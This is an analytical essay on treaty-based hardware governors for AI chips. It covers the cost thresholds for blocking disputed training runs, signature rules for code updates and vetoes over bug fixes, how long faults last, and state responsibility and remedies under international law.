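A simple calculation can help drafters choose between blocking and allowing. Suppose the run has an 80% chance of being lawful, delay costs the company $5 million a day, and the dispute lasts 60 days. A wrongful block would cost $300 million, and an 80% chance of that makes the expected cost $240 million.

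Allowing the run carries a 20% chance of letting a forbidden one finish. If a forbidden run would do H dollars of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × H. Blocking is worth it only if 0.2 × H is more than $240 million, so H must be more than $1.2 billion.

In general, if p is the chance that the run is lawful, the harm has to exceed

p ÷ (1 − p) × daily cost of delay × length of the dispute in days

With the cost of delay still at $5 million a day, the threshold changes as follows.

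| Chance that the run is lawful | 10-day dispute | 60-day dispute | One-year dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| 80% | $200 million | $1.2 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 95% | $950 million | $5.7 billion | $34.7 billion |

A faster procedure therefore makes a cautious interim rule much easier to justify. A sensible rule would keep the block for the first ten days while engineers replay the case. If they reproduce a bug such as double counting, the chance that the run is lawful rises to nearly 100%, and the chips should be allowed to continue. If the code followed its specification and the dispute is about the word "training", the chance may still be close to 50%, and the argument for keeping the block is stronger.

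The $5 million figure also needs checking. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for one advanced chip in one of their estimates. At that price, leaving a thousand chips idle costs $48,000 a day. A loss of $5 million a day would be realistic for about 100,000 idle chips, or for a company losing sales because its model was late. The cost falls if the governors block only the disputed run and leave the chips free for other work, provided the company has saved its records.

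A model trained with 1.23 × 10^24 operations would be well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. That run alone seems unlikely to cause more than a billion dollars of damage today, although states that agreed on the lower limit would presumably have done so because they feared what such runs might produce.

The calculation leaves out a lot. It gives no weight to delaying a run that turns out to be forbidden, on the view that the company had no right to it. It also assumes somebody knows how likely the run is to be lawful, but the two governments would probably give very different figures. The interpretation body could quickly offer a provisional estimate, but that would also be a guess.

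The most serious omission is irreversible harm. A fund could compensate the company for a wrongful delay, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once someone had copied it. If a forbidden run might cause large-scale, permanent damage, drafters have good reason to keep the block even when its expected cost is higher than that of release. As a compromise, the company could finish the run and lock the model away until the decision. This would save only the last week of computing, because the company still could not use the model, but it would save more if the run had months left.

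The sum also leaves out strategic advantage. In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, an agreement is stable only if the first bloc to abandon it would have less than about a 74% chance of winning the race that followed. That figure depends on assumed values, but it shows why a government might care more about a rival's head start than about a company's losses. One side could gain such a head start if a forbidden run is released, or if a lawful run is wrongly blocked for 60 days while the other side's chips keep working. A government might therefore prolong a weak case just to keep its rival's chips idle.

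## Correcting the code and settling what the error caused

Suppose the interpretation body rules on day 60 that repeated operations do not count as training. The company's government has won, but the chips still run the code that stopped the company. Engineers must correct that code, the approvers sign the new version, and the chips install it. The parties then have to settle how to deal with the effects of the old version.

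### How new code reaches the chips

Each governor leaves the factory with the approvers' public keys inside it. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that checks an update against those keys. The governor hashes the new code and checks the signatures that came with it, ignoring any from a party not on its list of approvers and counting each approver only once. It accepts the update if it finds at least k valid signatures from the n approvers.

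Aarne and Petrie describe a basic configuration in which k equals n, so every approver has a veto. They expect major states to insist on this. If k were lower, the other states could together sign rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country, without that country's approval.

A signed update has no effect until somebody installs it. Voluntary installation is enough for chips that only report, because the report identifies the version. But if the chips block, an operator who preferred the old rules could keep them by not installing the update. To prevent this, each version could expire after a fixed period, such as three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions, which are likely to need the most repairs. Alternatively, chips could require a periodic licence that states a minimum version number. The governor would stop the chip if the licence ran out or the installed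 version was too old. Operators can deliver licences by any channel, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

Unless enough approvers extend an expiring version, the chips lock down or fall back on a baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues define as simple and relatively restrictive. Aarne and Petrie's baseline would allow any computation on a small enough scale, and they compare it to a bill of rights. They think it would be very hard to build this baseline into early governors, so the first agreements should plan for a complete lockdown.

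The code will need routine updates even if no state wants new rules. Aarne and Petrie expect that engineers will have to patch it as AI changes to keep it in line with "the spirit of the rules that were agreed on earlier". A state that can veto new rules can therefore also block these patches.

### A veto over the repair

In a hypothetical treaty with three approvers, A, B and C, new code needs all three signatures, and any two approvers can extend the old code. A bug halves the operation count on one chip design, which only A's companies use. Those companies can train models with up to 2 × 10^24 operations, while everyone else has to stop at 10^24. B's engineers find the bug and write a correction, but A refuses to sign it.

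As the expiry date approaches, B and C can either extend the faulty code, which leaves A's companies with twice the legal limit, or refuse, which locks down the chips in all three countries. The threat of a lockdown may work if A has the most to lose from idle chips. The threat fails if A has also found a way to bypass its governors, because then only B's and C's chips would stop. Aarne and Petrie consider that case particularly dangerous.

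Suppose the bug doubles the count on A's chips instead. A's companies have to stop at 5 × 10^23, and B and C benefit from every day the correction is delayed. A cannot install the correction alone. It cannot even let the faulty code expire, because B and C have enough signatures to extend it.

Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension gives different states leverage.

| Signatures needed to extend | If the bug favours A | If the bug hurts A and favours B and C |
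|---|---|---|
| One | A can keep the faulty code running alone | B or C can keep it running alone |
| Two | B and C together can end it by locking every chip | B and C together can keep it running |
| Three | B or C can end it by locking every chip | A can end it by locking every chip |

In every case, the injured state needs the others' signatures to get the correction, and the most it can do is threaten to shut everything down.

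Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such a broad veto, because AI development could affect the whole world and arguably needs the consent of every major stakeholder. That argument is reasonable for new rules but much weaker for repairs, because A's veto would preserve a limit of 2 × 10^24 that B and C never agreed to.

### Ways around the veto

The treaty could require fewer signatures for an update that carries out a ruling. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for a change to the whole system and a smaller majority for a change to a parameter file within a set range. After a ruling, two of the three approvers might be enough, provided the interpretation body had also signed the exact patch.

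The governor can verify those signatures, but not that the patch does only what the ruling requires. B and C could add a few lines that slow A's chips. Running the agreed test cases first would help, but might miss lines written to stay inactive during a test. Allowing the lower threshold only for the parameter file would be safer. Drafters could make each disputed counting choice, such as whether repeated operations count, a setting in that file. Carrying out the ruling would then mean changing one setting. This wouldn't work for the halving bug, which is in the program itself.

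Approvers could also commit to signing in advance. The simplest commitment is a treaty duty to sign within, say, 14 days of a ruling. A state that refused would be breaking the treaty, but the chips would keep running the old code. For a stronger guarantee, the approvers could deposit signatures with the interpretation body. Each signature covers the hash of one particular program, so the approvers can't sign a patch before it is written. They could, however, sign two finished versions, one that counts repeated operations and one that doesn't, and the body could release whichever matched its ruling. Because governors generally reject versions older than the one they have, the approvers would have to sign a new pair with every routine update.

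Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can also change how governors accept later updates. The approvers could use this to let the interpretation body authorise repairs with its own key. That would cover bugs nobody had foreseen, but anyone who stole the key or coerced its holders could change the rules on every chip. Dividing the key among officials in several countries would reduce this risk.

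The last option is an automatic return to the previous version if no correction arrives by a deadline. Nobody has to sign anything at that point, so nobody can block it. But a state that preferred the old rules could dispute every new version and wait for the deadline. The previous version may also contain the same bug, or security flaws that the newer one fixed. Returning to the baseline ruleset would be more predictable, but Petrie and Aarne warn that if a permanent fallback version turns out to have a security flaw, the parties cannot patch it without the users' cooperation.

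Lowering the threshold for disputed settings, but only after a ruling, seems the best of these options. It leaves almost all of the veto that major states are likely to demand. For a bug in the program itself, none of these remedies is both quick and safe, so the treaty would probably have to rely on the duty to sign and on penalties for refusing.

### How long a fault lasts

Suppose it takes 10 days to detect a fault, 60 days to decide the dispute and 14 days to collect the signatures. A routine update might have come out just before the correction, in which case operators could keep using it for up to 90 more days. The fault would last

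10 + 60 + 14 + 90 = 174 days

A company whose run was wrongly blocked would wait only 84 days, because it would install the correction immediately. If the bug allows too much, the operators who benefit have no reason to hurry and could use the last 90 days as well. In those 174 days, the thousand-chip cluster from the earlier example could finish three runs of 1.8 × 10^24 operations, at about 52 days each. Because the bug halves the count, the chips would record each run as 9 × 10^23 and allow it.

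If each version expired after 30 days, the total would fall to 114. Petrie and Aarne caution that very frequent renewals would burden operators. For chips kept offline for security, they suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

The 90-day limit also holds only if nobody extends the old version. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver could sign the correction in public and secretly extend the faulty code for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to the version they run, but a government could claim that some chips had gone missing. They also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

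The ten-day figure for detection is the least reliable of the four. It is realistic when a company complains that its run has stopped. But no company would complain about a run that should have stopped and didn't, so that kind of bug could go unnoticed for a year, raising the total to 529 days. Regularly running small test jobs with known totals would probably shorten the time such a bug lasts more than any change to the signing rules would.

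### When a patch changes the treaty

Because the approvers can install any code they all sign, the parties need a way to tell whether a patch applies the treaty or amends it. A sensible test is whether the treaty, correctly interpreted, already required the new result. A patch that stops double counting passes, and one that changes 10^24 to 9 × 10^23 fails. A patch that leaves repeated operations out of the count passes if the interpretation body has ruled that "training" excludes them. Without a ruling, the approvers would choose between two readings, possibly on behalf of parties that had no say.

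The same patch can be routine under one treaty and an amendment under another. Take the earlier sparse model, which uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. If the treaty limits operations and the engineers chose 6ND as an estimate, they can correct the formula to count only the parameters in use. But if the states wrote 6ND into the treaty and defined N as the total number of parameters, the correction changes what they agreed to, and the engineers don't have the authority to make it, even if it might serve the treaty's purpose better.

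*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for the two kinds of change. An ordinary amendment needs a majority of all the parties to vote for it at a special conference, with none against. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified or accepted it.

A change to the annexes can avoid ratification if it concerns only administrative or technical matters. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties. These steps can take up to 420 days. If any state objects, the full conference decides on the change, including whether it is really technical.

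The first changes to the list of controlled chemicals took longer than that. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of toxic chemicals, after someone used an unlisted chemical in an attack in Salisbury, England, that March. The council recommended the addition in January 2019, but one state objected. The conference adopted it that November, together with a separate Russian proposal, according to the decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Both changes came into force for Canada in February 2021, more than two years after the first proposal. China Daily reported that the head of the organisation that administers the convention called the decisions a first in the history of the convention's chemicals annex.

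A governor could not wait that long for a bug fix, but the procedure would work with shorter deadlines. Two days for the engineers' evaluation, five for a recommendation and seven for objections would fit within the 14 days allowed for signing. The approvers would still have to sign the code itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also avoids some arguments about what "technical" means by specifying how certain provisions can be changed. Every change to the chemicals annex goes through the simplified procedure, even though adding a chemical can give states new duties. Some other provisions can never be changed this way, including certain definitions for inspections that one state demands of another. An AI treaty could similarly list memory settings and message formats as technical, and exclude the 10^24 limit, the definition of a training run and the number of signatures needed for an update.

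Whether a patch also needs domestic approval depends on each country's constitution. In the United States, an amendment to a treaty generally needs the Senate's consent, as the treaty itself did. A legislature that accepts a treaty with a simplified procedure for changes has in effect agreed to later changes within that procedure's scope. A patch outside that scope may need a new vote, and even a technical patch may require a government to change its own regulations. The chips would run a signed patch even if these steps were unfinished. If an official signed too early, the government might later argue that the official had no authority to bind it. But the Vienna Convention allows a state to escape a treaty commitment on that ground only if the commitment obviously violated a domestic rule of fundamental importance. Sending legislatures a plain description of each patch before the approvers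 sign it would prevent some of these disputes.

### Who is responsible for what the governor did

In 2001, the International Law Commission adopted general rules on when a state is responsible for a breach and what it then owes. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces them. The rules are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. It is settled that a state is responsible if its conduct breaches an international obligation. How the rules apply to a governor is still disputed, because no court has decided such a case.

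A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. None of the articles mentions machines, but an official who signs faulty code acts for the state, and so does one who refuses to sign a correction, because an omission can also be a breach. In most cases, a tribunal could attribute the officials' decisions to the state without deciding whether a chip can act for it.

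*Treaty-Following AI* argues that the articles should be interpreted, as the technology develops, to also cover the acts of AI agents that states deploy. This is a proposal for how the law should develop. It would matter more for a governor that used an AI model to interpret the treaty than for one that ran a fixed program.

The treaty would need to oblige each government to prevent forbidden training runs, because a private company's run is not automatically an act of its government. A government that accepted this obligation could be in breach as soon as a forbidden run took place, even if no official had ordered it.

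Suppose the halving bug lets a company in A complete a run of 1.8 × 10^24, and A's government honestly believed the official count. The articles contain no general defence of honest mistake, so whether A is in breach depends largely on the treaty's wording. If A promised to "ensure" that no run exceeded the limit, it is probably in breach however careful it was. If it promised to "take all reasonable measures", its use of code signed by every approver would be strong evidence that it had kept its promise.

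A's government might also argue that B and C consented to the run when they signed the code. Valid consent excuses an act, but only within the limits of what the other state agreed to. B and C agreed to let the chips run a program that they thought counted correctly, and nobody asked them about a run of 1.8 × 10^24. Consent must be clear, and an error can invalidate it. B and C also cannot consent for the treaty's other parties. The argument therefore looks weak, unless B and C knew about the bug when they signed.

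Force majeure is an even weaker excuse for A. It requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to keep the obligation. A faulty counter doesn't make it impossible to stay below 10^24, since the company could have estimated the total another way. A state also loses this excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it accepted the risk. The excuse fits better when a run is wrongly blocked and B wants to release it but C does not. If B has already signed the correction, it can fairly say it could do nothing more. But its signature on the original code might still count against it.

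The engineers who maintain the code may work for an international organisation rather than for the approvers. The articles do not settle whether such an organisation is responsible for its conduct, or whether states are responsible for it, so each approver could blame the organisation. The parties can prevent this by writing their own rules on responsibility into the treaty, because special rules take precedence over the articles.

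### Paying for a blocked run and undoing a forbidden one

Under settled law, a state that has broken an obligation must end the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation. It should restore the earlier situation if it can and pay for any remaining financial loss, including lost profits that the other side can establish. For harm that neither remedy can repair, it owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or apology.

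If a run was wrongly blocked, the approvers can undo part of the harm by signing the correction so that the company can finish the run. Compensation can cover much of the remaining loss. An 84-day delay would cost about $4 million at the earlier price of $48,000 a day for a thousand idle chips, or $420 million at $5 million a day.

It is less clear when the breach began. A's government would say it began on the first day, because the approvers had a duty to keep the code in line with the text. B and C would say it began only if the approvers missed the 14-day deadline after the ruling. On their view, the company would get nothing if everyone signed by day 84. That would be harsh on a company that had done nothing wrong, so the parties could set up a fund to pay for wrongful blocks without requiring proof of a breach.

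If there is no fund and several states are responsible for the same breach, A can claim against any of them. It cannot recover more than it lost, and the state that pays can seek contributions from the others. B and C will point out that A also signed the code. Under the articles, a tribunal must take account of an injured state's deliberate or negligent contribution to its own loss. Signing code that had passed every agreed test would probably not be negligent, but ignoring strange totals from A's own tests might be. A can also lose its claim by waiving it or acquiescing, which is another reason to protest early.

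A wrongly permitted run is much harder to settle, because nobody can undo the training. Ethereum's users could return the missing ether by changing a ledger, but if a company deletes a model and every copy it knows of, its engineers will still remember what they learned. Other models may already have been trained on its output, and if the company has published the model, other people will have copies. B and C would also struggle to put a price on A's head start.

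The treaty therefore needs its own remedy for such runs. If the company or its government knew about the bug, the treaty could require the company to delete the model under inspectors' supervision. If neither knew, the company could lock the model away while the named authority considered it as if the company had sought approval before training. If the authority refused, the fund could repay the cost of the run. For 1.8 × 10^24 operations on the thousand-chip cluster, the chip time would cost about $2.5 million. The model might be worth far more, but the company would have no strong claim to profits from a run that the treaty prohibited.

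If A still refused to cooperate, B and C might want to stop its chips. The articles allow countermeasures, in which an injured state suspends its own obligations towards the responsible state to make it comply. The injured state must normally first ask the responsible state to comply and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They must also stop if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides, as long as the responsible state cooperates with the tribunal in good faith.

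Refusing to extend the code would be hard to justify under these rules, because it would lock chips in every country, and a breach by A does not excuse B and C from their obligations to other states. Locking only A's chips would be easier to defend, but it would require a licence for each device, which Aarne and Petrie discuss as a separate mechanism. If the chips did not already need such licences, the approvers could add the requirement only through an update, which A would have to sign.
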